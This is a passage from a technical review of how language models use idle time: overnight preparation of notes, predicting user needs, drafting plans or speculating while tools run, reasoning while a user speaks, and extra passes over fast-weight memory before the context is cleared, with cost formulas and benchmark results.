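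$$S + Ntb < NtB, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad N > \frac{S}{t(B-b)}$$

Take some invented numbers: an overnight run of 20,000 tokens that cuts each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. This is how the costs compare for ten questions, in units of one offline token:

| Price ratio $t$ | Without preparation | With preparation | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 40,000 | more than 2.5 |
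| 2 | 20,000 | 24,000 | more than 12.5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22,000 | more than 25 |

Preparation cuts the total cost of answering ten questions by a factor of 2.5 when $t = 10$, but more than doubles it when $t = 1$. However many questions arrive, preparation can't reduce the cost by more than a factor of $B/b$, which is 5 here.

Lin and colleagues also report a 2.5-fold saving at ten questions per context, and they too assume $t = 10$, because computing optimised for speed can cost roughly ten times as much. A customer who pays the same price for computing before and after the question arrives has $t = 1$, unless they also count the value of users' waiting time. Lin and colleagues found sleep-time compute less favourable with few questions per context, as the formula predicts.

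The test questions were also well suited to sharing work done in advance. For each grade-school problem, o3-mini wrote about ten more questions. In one problem, a girl called Sofia has 33 building blocks, 5 stuffed animals and twice as many action figures as both together. The total of blocks and stuffed animals, 38, is the answer to one of the new questions and a step towards several others. Another new question mentions "the 49 bouncy balls", which gives away the answer to the original problem. Real tenants' questions about a lease may overlap less, since each could concern an unrelated clause.

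The formula leaves out two costs. The notes make every later prompt longer, though this usually matters little. If they add 2,000 tokens, and reading a cached token costs a fiftieth as much as writing one, each answer costs the equivalent of 40 more tokens and the break-even point moves from 2.5 to about 2.6. Notes that don't help are a bigger problem. If only a fraction $p$ of the questions benefit, the average saving per question shrinks by that fraction:

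$$N > \frac{S}{p\,t(B-b)}$$

With $p = 0.25$, the first row of the table needs more than ten questions instead of 2.5.

The measured cost per answer also falls as more questions use the same precomputed work. *MemoryCPT* (2026), which builds a store of notes from long conversations, puts the cost at $0.026 per answer if the store serves one question and about $0.0006 if it serves 100. With many more questions, the cost of building the store becomes negligible and the cost per answer approaches $0.00035.

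Break-even points vary widely, partly because systems prepare different things. *CoMem* (2026) stores the vectors that a network computes partway through its layers, so later calls can skip the lower ones. *AtlasNav* (2026) prepares a large document collection for a search agent. The preparation costs 127.68 yuan and saves 0.27 or 0.85 yuan per question, depending on which method it replaces.

| What the system prepares | Questions needed to break even |
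|---|---|
| *CoMem*, 32,000 tokens of text | about 5.5 to 11 |
| *CoMem*, 128,000 tokens | about 26 to 37 |
| *CoMem*, 1 million tokens | about 180 to 421 |
| *AtlasNav*, against the dearer rival | 151 |
| *AtlasNav*, against the cheaper rival | 469 |

The *CoMem* figures compare running times, not prices, and the figures for the two shorter lengths assume answers of at most 128 tokens. With 512-token answers, one of the 32,000-token configurations needs 94 questions to break even, and another never does. The *AtlasNav* figures count only the cost of converting text into searchable vectors, so the true break-even points are higher. Neither system writes out inferences as Lin and colleagues' does, but both show that preparing a large collection for a handful of questions can easily use more resources than it saves.

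### Guessing the question

The fraction $p$ depends on how well the model can anticipate what people will ask. To measure this, Lin and colleagues used a separate model, Llama 2 70B, to calculate the probability of each grade-school question given its context. They sorted the questions into five groups by this probability. Sleep-time compute had its largest advantage in the most predictable group, and the advantage shrank as the questions became harder to predict.

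One of the most predictable problems describes a grape field, its yield and a harvest every 12 months, and the question is how many grapes the owner can harvest in two years. In one of the least predictable, two people have 199 minutes to walk to a shop, and the question is how much time they have left "if they have already wasted 48 minutes to get a coffee". Computation done before the question arrived could not have used the 48 minutes, because that figure appears only in the question.

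That example suggests that the score reflects several factors. Some questions are unpredictable because they bring new facts. The researchers also note that the predictable questions are far simpler. Length alone also tends to lower a question's total probability. The result supports the idea that preparation works better for foreseeable questions, but it doesn't separate the effect of foreseeability from that of difficulty.

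*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction more directly. After each reply, its assistant guesses what the user will need next, scores the guesses for relevance and timeliness, and looks up material for the best ones. If a user has just scheduled a project review, it might prepare an outline for the slides. The researchers compared this assistant with one that does nothing between turns and one that searches in the background without predicting. All three ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 200 simulated conversations.

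| Assistant | Turns to meet all essential needs | Background tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the user | 8.11 | 0 |
| Searches without predictions | 8.04 | 69,800 |
| Searches for predicted needs | 6.91 | 111,800 |

Prediction cut the number of turns by 14.8%, while undirected searching cut it by 0.9%. Prediction also did better in a smaller test that gave both versions the same search budget, so the extra tokens are not the reason for the difference. Raising that budget helped the assistant anticipate more needs, up to about 43% of the predictable ones, but the number of turns no longer fell steadily.

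Users' needs are easier to predict in these conversations than in real ones, because the benchmark's designers gave each simulated user a chain of needs in which some follow naturally from others. For example, a user might ask how to join a pension plan after hearing what the employer contributes. In the paper's example conversation about savings, the assistant with background processing finishes in six turns instead of nine. But part of that reduction came from its first reply, which happened to cover three needs before any background processing had run.

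Saving an average of 1.2 turns takes about 93,000 background tokens per turn. Preparation can also do harm. In a conversation about which museum objects to conserve first, the assistant that waited met all 14 of the user's needs, while the one that used predictions anticipated 30% of the predictable needs but met only 7 of the 14 overall. Hu and colleagues suggest that the material it added unprompted took up room needed for the user's actual questions.

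### An older trade

Computer scientists have long designed systems that do work in advance so they can answer faster later, and Lin and colleagues point to several precedents. A memory cache keeps recently used data close to the processor because a program may soon need it again. Prefetching goes further and loads data before the program requests it.

A data cube, a database technique from the 1990s, removes the need to guess which totals users will ask for by computing them all in advance. Suppose the property company records ten attributes of each lease, such as city, year and type of building. The database can compute total rents for every combination of attributes, and any question about a total then needs only a lookup. But ten attributes already give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to group the leases, and each new attribute doubles the number. The cube also can't answer questions that aren't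 about totals, such as whether a tenant may keep a dog.

Knowledge compilation applies the same idea to logic. A car maker might have thousands of rules about which options go together, and a customer who has chosen three options wants to know whether any permitted car includes them all. Answering from the rules alone can require a very long search. Software can instead convert the rules once into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart, after which each check takes time proportional to the diagram's size. But for some sets of rules, the diagram is exponentially larger than the rules. For certain kinds of question, theorists have shown that no compact form can work for every set of rules, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is wrong. Even unlimited time to prepare therefore does not always make later questions quick to answer, because the results may be too large to store.

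A language model's notes are more flexible than a data cube or a decision diagram, since a paragraph about a lease can help with questions that nobody foresaw, but they come with no guarantee. A bad guess also does more harm than in ordinary prefetching, because a program can ignore prefetched data it doesn't need, while $c'$ goes into the prompt whatever the user asks. This may cause the distraction that Lin and colleagues suspect at high budgets.

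*PerCache* (2026) is closer to a traditional cache. While a phone is charging, a model on the device predicts questions its owner might ask, based on stored documents and earlier queries, and saves the answers. The documents can change, a problem the maths tests leave out, so the system marks affected answers as outdated and refreshes them in a later idle period. Overnight notes on a lease would need the same treatment whenever the parties amend the lease, which adds to $S$.

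### Waiting for the question instead

Several recent systems leave most of the work until the question arrives. *General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research* (2025) compares preparing notes in advance to ahead-of-time compilation in programming, and waiting for the question to just-in-time compilation. It argues that notes made in advance compress the original records and inevitably lose details that a later question may need. Its system keeps the full records and prepares only a light summary in advance.

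Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Memory Construction*, tested this approach on models from 2026. Offline, their system, T²Mem, writes a short entry for each past conversation, with its main events, people and dates and a link to the original. When a question comes in, the model reads the most relevant entries, takes notes, and decides whether to look at more entries or open a full conversation. It can do this for up to five rounds. The researchers compared it with systems that build elaborate memories in advance. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, these were the results for T²Mem and LightMem, one of the strongest of those systems:

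| Model | T²Mem | LightMem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.8% | 77.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 85.2% | 77.6% |

The whole gap comes from one kind of question. Of the benchmark's 500 questions, 56 ask about something the assistant, rather than the user, said earlier. With Qwen3.5-27B, T²Mem answers 55 of these correctly and LightMem 14, as calculated from the percentages. On the other 444 questions, LightMem is slightly ahead, 373 to 369. With Gemma4-31B, it leads on those questions 382 to 370. LightMem's notes had apparently dropped much of what the assistant said. These results therefore support the argument about lost details, but they give no evidence that reasoning works better after the question arrives when the details are still available.

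T²Mem also relies on its offline step. On LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, Wang and colleagues removed the prepared entries and had the model work from the raw conversations. With Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.7% and total token use rose by about a third, from 8.8 million to 11.8 million. With Gemma4-31B, accuracy hardly changed, but token use rose by more than 60%. Preparing a modest index in advance avoided a lot of later searching and did not require choosing which details to discard before the question arrived.

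The same choice comes up for agents that learn from earlier tasks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, keep complete records of successful attempts and have a model write advice only when it can see the new task. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, this raised the success rate to 61.0%, compared with 41.0% for SkillOS, which writes reusable skills after each task. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout, without extra training. The systems differ in more than timing, so the 20-point gap can't be attributed to timing alone.

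Zhou and colleagues point out that waiting also makes a note-writing model easier to train. If the model writes advice for the current task, the result shows immediately whether the advice was good. Notes made in advance may help only many tasks later, when it is hard to tell which notes helped.

*Panini* (2026) criticises the output of sleep-time compute as unstructured and instead converts documents into a network of linked questions and answers. When a query arrives, the system can follow the links from one fact to the next without further calls to a language model. It had the best average score on six question-answering benchmarks, and the model read 2 to 30 times fewer tokens per answer than with competing methods.

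Leaving the work until the question arrives makes the user wait. The system in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) searches its records in several rounds after each question. On the LoCoMo benchmark, it usually stops after three rounds, but answering a question still takes 13.8 seconds, longer than with systems that look up their notes once.

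## What can a model do while it waits in the middle of a task?

Suppose a tenant asks the property company's assistant whether last month's rent has arrived. The model calls the payments database and, by default, does nothing more until the result comes back. The program could use those seconds to call the model again and have it think ahead. This thinking serves the tenant's request, so it isn't background computation, but like overnight work on the lease, it requires the model to reason without an input that matters. It also allows a more direct test of timing, because the same model can do the same kind of reasoning a few seconds later, once it has the result.

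Most waits are short, but a few are very long. *SPORK* (2026) found that tools took 16% to 37% of agents' running time on three sets of tasks. When agents browsed the web, the median call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. Coding agents can wait much longer, because they run builds and tests. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 long coding runs by Claude and Codex agents and found that the average run spent 9,315 seconds, about 2.6 hours, inside tools.

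### Drafting plans while a tool runs

The system in *IdleSpec* uses the wait to draft plans. One of its test questions asks which country held the football World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League. The club is Chelsea, which won in May 2021, so the answer is France, the World Cup winner of 2018. At each step, the system does the following:

1. The model calls a tool, such as a search for the winner of the 2022 World Cup.
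2. While the tool runs, the program repeatedly prompts the model for a plan. A "progressive" prompt tells it to assume that the search will succeed and to plan the next step. A "recovery" prompt tells it to assume that the search will fail and to suggest a different approach.
3. When the result arrives, the program discards any unfinished draft and gives the model the result together with up to five finished plans. The model may use them, change them or ignore them.
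4. The model judges whether the task is on track, which affects the mix of prompts during the next wait.

In the World Cup example, one recovery plan was to check whether "holder" meant the winner of the last tournament before Chelsea's victory. The agent followed it and answered France. Without the drafts, the same model answered Argentina, the 2022 winner.

The program picks between the two prompts at random, with odds that depend on the earlier judgements. It draws a number from a Beta distribution and uses the progressive prompt if the number is above 0.5. The distribution starts out uniform between 0 and 1 and shifts upwards with each "on track" judgement. After three of these and no others, the chance of using the progressive prompt is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. Adjusting the odds this way may not matter much. On 50 search questions, it scored 65.3%, compared with 63.3% for fixed odds,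 a difference of one question.

The researchers tested the system on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches, files and code, and on those 50 search questions, which come from a benchmark called FRAMES. They compared it with an agent that does nothing during waits, one that reflects on each result after it arrives ("sequential revision"), and one that uses sleep-time compute. These are the average scores:

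| Model | Nothing during waits | Sequential revision | Sleep-time compute | Plans during waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9% | 32.1% | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2% | 34.2% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.5% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 55.6% |

Drafting plans added almost no time. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, GAIA's hardest tasks took an average of 376 seconds with the drafts and 374 without. The accuracy gain depended on tool calls lasting long enough for the model to draft. On tasks where more than three quarters of the tool calls were shorter than one reasoning step, accuracy stayed at 50%. It rose from 39% to 46% on tasks where fewer than a quarter were that short.

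The researchers also tested the agent on 22 machine-learning competitions, in which it often waits while a model trains. The agent won medals in ten with the drafts, nine with sequential revision and eight with neither. They ran each setup only once, so these results add little evidence.

### Before the result or after it?

The table above seems to favour thinking before the result arrives. But sequential revision turns out to be a weak way of thinking afterwards. On GAIA's middle level, the researchers also tested an agent that writes a new plan after each result. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-4B:

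| Method | Accuracy | Tokens during waits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 26.4% | 0 | 7,126 |
| Sequential revision | 27.9% | 0 | 11,354 |
| Plan after each result | 32.2% | 0 | 12,234 |
| Sleep-time compute | 21.3% | 3,393 | 7,048 |
| Plans during waits | 31.8% | 5,284 | 5,966 |

Planning afterwards did as well as planning during the wait, since the 0.4-point difference is less than one of the 86 tasks. The total number of tokens was also similar. So for this model and these tasks, reasoning after the input could replace reasoning before it, but planning during the wait halved the number of tokens that delay the answer. Doing both raised accuracy to 35.3%, though the extra computation alone may explain the gain.

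*Second Thought* (Sun, Yang et al., 2026) separates the timing of the extra reasoning from its content more clearly. As soon as the agent chooses an action, four copies of the model start writing in parallel. One checks the plan's assumptions, one recalls earlier instructions, one plans the next step for different possible results, and one looks for alternative strategies. They write separate thoughts of at most 25 words each, so very little is lost if they are interrupted. When the action's result arrives, the program stops them and adds their finished thoughts to the main conversation.

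The researchers compared this with forcing the main chain of thought to continue until it had used at least as many extra tokens. They also tried letting the four copies finish while the agent waited for them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had these results on 150 software tasks:

| Setup | Tasks solved | Tokens in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.7% | 23,800 |
| Longer main chain | 49.3% | 54,500 |
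| Four copies, stopped when the result arrives | 52.0% | 20,300 |
| Four copies, allowed to finish | 56.7% | at most 48,400 |

The best setup gave up most of the time saving, so the short wait limited the extra reasoning rather than making it useful. The instructions on what to think about seem to have mattered more. The four copies solved 85 tasks when allowed to finish, while the longer main chain solved 74 with a similar number of tokens in sequence. This comparison is crude, though, because the software lengthened the chain simply by stopping the model from ending its reasoning. Nobody tested the same four prompts after the result had arrived.

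The early thoughts replaced some later reasoning. When Sun and colleagues replayed steps from 100 runs without them, the model wrote 316 reasoning tokens in the next turn, compared with 196 when the thoughts were included. In a separate timing test on 50 tasks, the median time per task fell from 257 to 229 seconds. But the four copies raised the cost per task by 66% to 182%, depending on the model, mostly because each copy has to read the whole conversation.

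### How early notes can mislead

With sleep-time compute, the agent got the World Cup question wrong. Before it had looked up any World Cup winner, the question in its notes had changed to which country Chelsea is in, with England as the answer. The agent then submitted England without searching further. In another example from the *IdleSpec* tests, the question was how much older the boxer Tyson Fury was than Mike Tyson when each lost his first fight. An earlier search had found Mike Tyson's correct date of birth, but the notes contained a wrong one instead, along with a defeat for Fury that never happened. The agent copied the notes' answer of 11 years, but the correct answer is 12.

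The researchers picked these examples to illustrate failures, so they show that a model can anchor on its own early guess, but not how often this happens. The drop from 26.4% to 21.3% on GAIA's middle level suggests that misleading notes are a real problem for small models. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, sleep-time compute barely changed the average score.

Plans seem safer than conclusions because they can be conditional, such as "if the search finds a date, do this; otherwise, do that." The model must also be free to reject them. On the FRAMES questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.3% when it could treat the plans as suggestions, but 57.3% when the program made it follow them, the same as with no plans.

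### Running the next step on a guess

A program can avoid anchoring altogether if it checks each guess against the real result and throws away everything that followed from a wrong one. This is called speculative execution, and processors have long used it to run instructions before it is clear whether a program will need them.

Suppose the payments database takes 10 seconds to answer, and the main model then needs 6 seconds and 600 tokens to decide what to do. A small model guesses the database's answer in 2 seconds, using 50 tokens. The program immediately starts the main model on the guess, which finishes at second 8. If the database returns exactly what the small model guessed, the next step is ready at second 10 instead of second 16. If not, the program discards the work and calls the main model as usual, having wasted tokens but no time.

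Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, give the saving from a correct guess as

$$\min(\ell_{\text{LLM}},\ \ell_{\text{env}} - \ell_{\text{spec}})$$

where $\ell_{\text{LLM}}$ is the main model's time, $\ell_{\text{env}}$ the tool's time and $\ell_{\text{spec}}$ the time needed to guess. Here that is the smaller of 6 and 8 seconds. If the tool took only one second, the guess would arrive too late to save anything. The averages depend on how often the guess is right:

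| Chance of a correct guess | Average time | Average extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 16.0 s | 0 |
| 20% | 14.8 s | 530 |
| 40% | 13.6 s | 410 |
| 80% | 11.2 s | 170 |

The lower success rates are the realistic ones. On six benchmarks, the small model's predictions in *Speculate with Memory* were exactly correct 12.5% to 20.5% of the time. When the model had records of earlier tasks to learn from, the best rates were 17.4% to 40%. At a 20% success rate, the program in the example takes 7.5% less time but writes almost twice as many tokens.

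Some settings are more predictable. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, had two copies of GPT-5 play chess. While one player thought about its move, a quicker version of GPT-5 guessed three likely moves, and the other player began working on a reply to each. One of the guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. The researchers also derived a formula for the share of time saved in a long run of steps:

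$$\frac{p}{1+p} \cdot \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a guess is right, $c$ is the average time of a normal call and $g$ is the average time of a guess. Even if guesses were instant and always right, they would cut the running time by only half, because this version doesn't guess ahead during a step that it has already started early. At the guesses' success rate in the chess games, the limit on the time saved is about 35%.

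Guessing several steps ahead can save more time. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026), a small model carries out a chain of actions in an isolated copy of the environment. If the main model's next action matches the first one in the chain, the system accepts the rest too. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, this cut running time by 44.9%, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. Accepting steps that the main model didn't choose brings back some of the risk of following a wrong guess.

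The program must also be able to undo any action it takes early. It can safely look up a payment that turns out not to be needed, but it can't unsend an eviction notice. Li, Ye and colleagues therefore run only actions that read data. Yu and colleagues also allow actions that change files, but they run them in private copies of the workspace. Before accepting a result, they check that the files it depended on are still current. Their method made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three coding benchmarks. Running an action early helped only if the tool took at least 1 to 12 seconds, depending on the setup.

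### Thinking while someone is speaking

A model also waits while a person is still talking, but by then it already has part of the input. In *SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a speech model receives the user's words in four-second pieces and reasons silently about each piece while the user says the next. If a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Seoul and then goes on to ask about car rental, the model can search for the flight while the traveller is still talking. On travel requests of this kind, the model completed 56.9% of its tool calls before the user had finished speaking.

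If a model starts reasoning while someone is still speaking, the end of the sentence may change the request. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models (2026)* therefore lets the model reason early but answer only after the speaker has finished. Training the model to choose when to think raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.3% and slightly shortened the reasoning that remained once the speaker had finished.

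A model can also think while it speaks. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina et al., 2025) runs two streams of text from one model, one for private thoughts and one for the spoken answer. Both streams use the same KV cache, but the software makes the tokens appear in a different order to each. In the speaking stream, the thoughts so far appear as reasoning that came before the answer, while in the thinking stream, the answer so far appears as an earlier turn in the conversation. At least every 20 thinking tokens, the software has the model judge whether its thoughts are sufficient for the next paragraph, and pauses the speech if they are not.

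Yakushev and colleagues measured accuracy and the total time during which a listener would hear silence. Qwen3-32B had these results on the AIME mathematics problems and on logic puzzles from ZebraLogic:

| Method | AIME accuracy | AIME silence | Puzzle accuracy | Puzzle silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks, then speaks | 53% | 1,915 s | 71% | 298 s |
| Speaks without thinking | 20% | 2 s | 37% | 4 s |
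| Thinks while speaking | 49% | 486 s | 68% | 16 s |

Overlapping reasoning with answering kept most of the benefit of reasoning and removed most of the silence. Eight minutes of silence remained on the AIME problems because the model can't output a result it hasn't worked out yet. Smaller models lost more accuracy, often because they answered before their reasoning supported the answer. When the researchers withheld part of a problem at first, accuracy fell more the later they added it.

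Commercial voice systems now divide the work between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The fast model from the AI company Thinking Machines processes sound, video and text in steps of 200 milliseconds and passes harder questions to the reasoning model. The company's *Interaction Models* reports that the fast model scored 75.7% alone on a set of spoken reasoning questions and 96.5% with the reasoning model's help. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes a similar design for ChatGPT, with GPT-5.5 as the reasoning model at launch. Both companies say the reasoning runs in the background, but it starts only when the user's request calls for it. The voice model can keep the conversation going in the meantime, but the user must wait for the reasoning to finish to hear its result.

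## What is lost when text leaves the context window, and can offline passes save it?

The assistant with overnight notes can still reopen the lease, and an agent waiting for a tool still has the whole conversation in its window. Some models have no such fallback. To save the memory that a KV cache takes up, engineers have built hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention layers with layers that hold fast weights. When the window of a hybrid model fills up, the software can clear the KV cache and carry on with the fast weights alone. Anything they failed to capture is then out of reach. Lee and colleagues tested whether the model copes better if it first goes over the text several more times. (The ICML conference lists their paper under an earlier title, *Language Models Need Sleep*. The paper by Behrouz and colleagues on changing the ordinary weights is a different work, though its title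 begins with the same words.)

### A memory that never grows

The fast weights of a layer form a matrix $S$, which the layer updates at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

$k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, as in ordinary attention. The layer scales down the old matrix by the factor $\alpha_t$, then adds the new value under the new key with strength $\beta_t$. To look something up, it multiplies the matrix by a query and gets a mixture of the values stored under keys similar to that query.

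Suppose the layer has to remember rents. Flat 3 has a rent of 900 and the key (1, 0), while flat 5 has a rent of 750 and the key (0, 1). If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the matrix is the single row (900, 750), and a query for flat 3 returns 900. We then add a third flat with a rent of 600. The first two keys already use both perpendicular directions, so the new key has to overlap with at least one of them. If the new key is (0.6, 0.8), storing the rent adds (360, 480) to the matrix, and the query for flat 3 now returns 1,260.

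Real matrices have far more directions, and the layers in several of the experiments partly erase what is already stored under a key before they write to it. But the matrix has a fixed size, so a long enough text will still cause clashes. A KV cache avoids them by storing every pair separately, but it grows with the text.

Even if stored facts don't interfere with each other, they may be in a form that is of little use later. If a lease sets the rent at 900 and raises it by 3% a year, the layer can store both numbers correctly, but a model that must give the rent for year ten in one forward pass still has to do the calculation within its layers. Alternatively, the model can do some of the calculation before the cache is cleared and store the result.

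### Thirty-two steps of Rule 110

One of the tasks requires very little storage and a lot of computation. Rule 110 is a procedure for updating a row of zeros and ones. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1. All cells change at once. With zeros beyond both ends, a row of eight cells develops like this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
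| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |

The model reads a starting row, loses it from the KV cache, and then has to predict what the row becomes after a fixed number of steps. The starting row fits easily into one context window.

The pairing trick that shortens the cup problem helps little with Rule 110. Two rearrangements of five cups combine into another rearrangement of five cups, but two steps of Rule 110 combine into a rule that depends on five cells and has 32 cases. Four steps depend on nine cells and have 512 cases, and 32 steps depend on 65 cells and have $2^{65}$ cases. Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is as hard as any problem in P, so a general shortcut is unlikely to exist.

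### Extra passes before the text goes

Lee and colleagues add computation at the moment when the window is full:

1. The model reads text in the ordinary way until it reaches the window's limit.
2. The software runs the text in the window through the network's layers $N$ times in total. Each new pass starts from the output of the previous one and updates the fast weights again.
3. The software clears the KV cache and keeps the fast weights.
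4. The model carries on, with one forward pass for each token it predicts.

With $N = 1$, this is an ordinary hybrid model. Each additional pass sends intermediate results back to the first layer, much as writing out a token does in a chain of thought, so four passes through a four-layer network allow a chain of computation 16 layers long. On each pass the layers apply their update rule again, which produces no text and involves no training on the document. The network learns to use the passes well during earlier training, which adjusts its ordinary weights so that the final state of the fast weights helps with later predictions.

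On Rule 110 with 32 steps, a small four-layer model without extra passes gave the exact answer about 10% of the time after nearly five billion training tokens, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. It reached about 20% with two passes and more than 30% with three or four. These are averages over seven runs. The window, the rule for clearing it and the computation at answer time were the same in every case. The researchers chose the learning rate that suited the model without extra passes, so the comparison slightly favours that model.

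### Questions about a path the model can no longer see

In Rule 110, the number of steps never changes, so what the model will have to work out is already fixed during training. A task called Depo is closer to overnight work on a lease, because the question isn't available in advance. The model first reads a shuffled list of links that form a closed loop, such as a→d, c→a, d→b and b→c. Later it gets questions such as "which letter is three hops after a?" The answer is c, by way of d and b.

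Each loop has up to 75 nodes and takes up to 300 tokens, but the window holds only 75 tokens. The software clears the cache several times while the model is reading, so all the links are gone from the cache by the time the ten questions arrive. The starting node and the number of hops, from 1 to 16, are random. An earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu found that models with fast weights do much worse on this task than ordinary transformers, although the fast weights have enough room for all the links.

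The model with one pass made little progress on questions of four or more hops, and the model with two passes stalled at eight. Only the model with four passes began to learn the 16-hop questions within the training budget. These results are consistent with a model that doubles the length of its jumps on each pass, first storing where two hops lead, then four, and so on, but they can't establish that it does.

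### Word problems with the question first

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues adapted two existing language models. Jet-Nemotron, with about 2 billion weights, is already a hybrid. Ouro, with 1.4 billion, already runs its layers repeatedly but has only attention layers, so the researchers inserted six fast-weight layers. They trained both models on GSM-Infinite, a set of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem requires one to eight operations and is 2,000 to 3,300 tokens long, including distracting sentences that resemble the relevant ones. The window holds 2,000 tokens.

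In another version, the software does not clear the whole cache at once. It always keeps the most recent tokens, up to a limit of 512, and drops only older ones. The results were:

| Model | Operations | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 6 | 41.9% | 61.5% |
| Ouro | 8 | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| Jet-Nemotron | 6 | 74.2% | 81.2% |
| Jet-Nemotron | 8 | 35.1% | 38.8% |
| Ouro, 512-token sliding window | 2 | 59.6% | 90.5% |

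In the version with the 2,000-token window, Ouro made up to four passes and Jet-Nemotron up to six, though Jet-Nemotron repeated only the middle half of its layers. Ouro may have gained more because it was originally trained to use repeated passes.

Ouro's gains on harder problems are better established than Jet-Nemotron's gain on eight operations, because Ouro's researchers repeated the training three times and measured accuracy at an earlier stage. On six operations, Ouro's average accuracy rose from 28.1% with one pass to 53.0% with four. If the 1,600 test problems are spread evenly over the eight levels of difficulty, each level has about 200, and Jet-Nemotron's gain amounts to about seven problems, which could easily be chance.

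The one-pass model also trained much less reliably across repeat runs. On two-operation problems it averaged 67.8% with a standard error of 14.9 points, while the four-pass model's standard error was 0.3. The repeat runs don't cover the sliding-window test, so part of the jump from 59.6% to 90.5% may come from an unlucky run of the baseline.

### Could the model have reasoned its way to the answer?

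None of the models in these experiments could write a chain of thought, and the GSM-Infinite training data contained no worked steps. The results therefore show a gain under a strict latency limit, but they do not show whether written reasoning would have done as well.

In Depo, writing out steps at answer time could probably have done much of what the extra offline passes did. The single-pass model began to have difficulty on questions with several hops. If it can reliably look up one link in its fast weights, it can write down the next node, look up the link from there, and repeat this 16 times. On Rule 110, it could copy the starting row out of the fast weights and then write the next 32 rows. Both methods use more tokens at answer time, but they only require the fast weights to store the original facts accurately. The theorems on chain of thought describe this kind of gain.

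The sliding-window result may be different. A problem with two operations needs little reasoning, so the baseline's low score suggests that it had trouble keeping or finding the relevant numbers. If a number is missing from the fast weights, reasoning after the cache is cleared can't recover it. The model could have written the number down before the text left the window, as coding agents do when they summarise a full window. The experiments don't compare repeated passes with such notes. A program that keeps the original text outside the model can also load it again.

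In GSM-Infinite, the question came before the text, so the model knew which facts to look for and taking notes would have been easy. These results are therefore evidence about reading when the question is already known. Only Depo tests preparation for an unknown question, and all its questions have the same form. A tenant might ask about a deadline, a repair or the meaning of a clause, and a representation that suits one of these questions may not suit the others.

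The extra passes also slow training, since doubling $N$ roughly halves the number of tokens the hardware can process per second. Lee and colleagues note that training through many passes can also be unstable. They did not test whether a deeper network with the same training compute would have done better with a single pass, though such a network would be slower at answer time, which the method is meant to avoid.

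### Extra passes without forgetting

If repeated passes only rescued text from deletion, they would be useless to a model that keeps its whole KV cache. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, tested this in November 2026 with ordinary transformers of up to 1.2 billion weights. After every 256 tokens, the model goes over those tokens again and refines their keys and values. A learned gate then mixes the old and new versions:

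$$K \leftarrow (1-\alpha_K) \odot K^{\text{new}} + \alpha_K \odot K$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the gate can set a different mixture for each number in the keys. The values are updated in the same way. Because the model has already predicted the tokens in this stretch, each token can now also attend to later ones within it. Unlike prewarming, these passes change the contents of the cache, so they can improve an answer.

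The researchers tested the models on code from projects that began after the training data was collected. To predict the next token equally well, the model without extra passes needed 2.10 times as much preceding code as the model with two passes in total, and 2.39 times as much as the model with four. On short texts, the extra passes never ran, and models trained to use them did slightly worse. The advantage was largest just after each set of passes and then shrank until the next one. Lee, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model prepares mainly for the tokens that come soon afterwards, which are easier to anticipate. If so, the passes are like written notes prepared overnight, which also help most with foreseeable questions.

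This study also compares extra computation before and during the answer, but with hidden passes instead of written reasoning. In one alternative to the sleep model, the network makes all four passes for every token, including those in the answer. This alternative took about 3.7 times as long to generate text. It predicted better than the sleep model at most positions in the text, but the sleep model did better towards the end. The researchers' explanation is that the alternative must use the same passes to predict the next token and to prepare the cache for later ones, and that these two jobs compete. The models in this comparison had only about 230 million weights.

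With a prompt of 128,000 tokens, making four passes lengthened the generation of the reply by only 7.6% but roughly quadrupled the wait for its first token. The user therefore waits much longer if the prompt and the question arrive together, but a server that receives a document such as a lease the night before could make the passes overnight. The researchers also suggest running them while the model waits for a tool or for the user. Here too, training takes about $N$ times as much computation, and the comparison matched the models on training tokens, not on computation.

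### Training a small cache for one document

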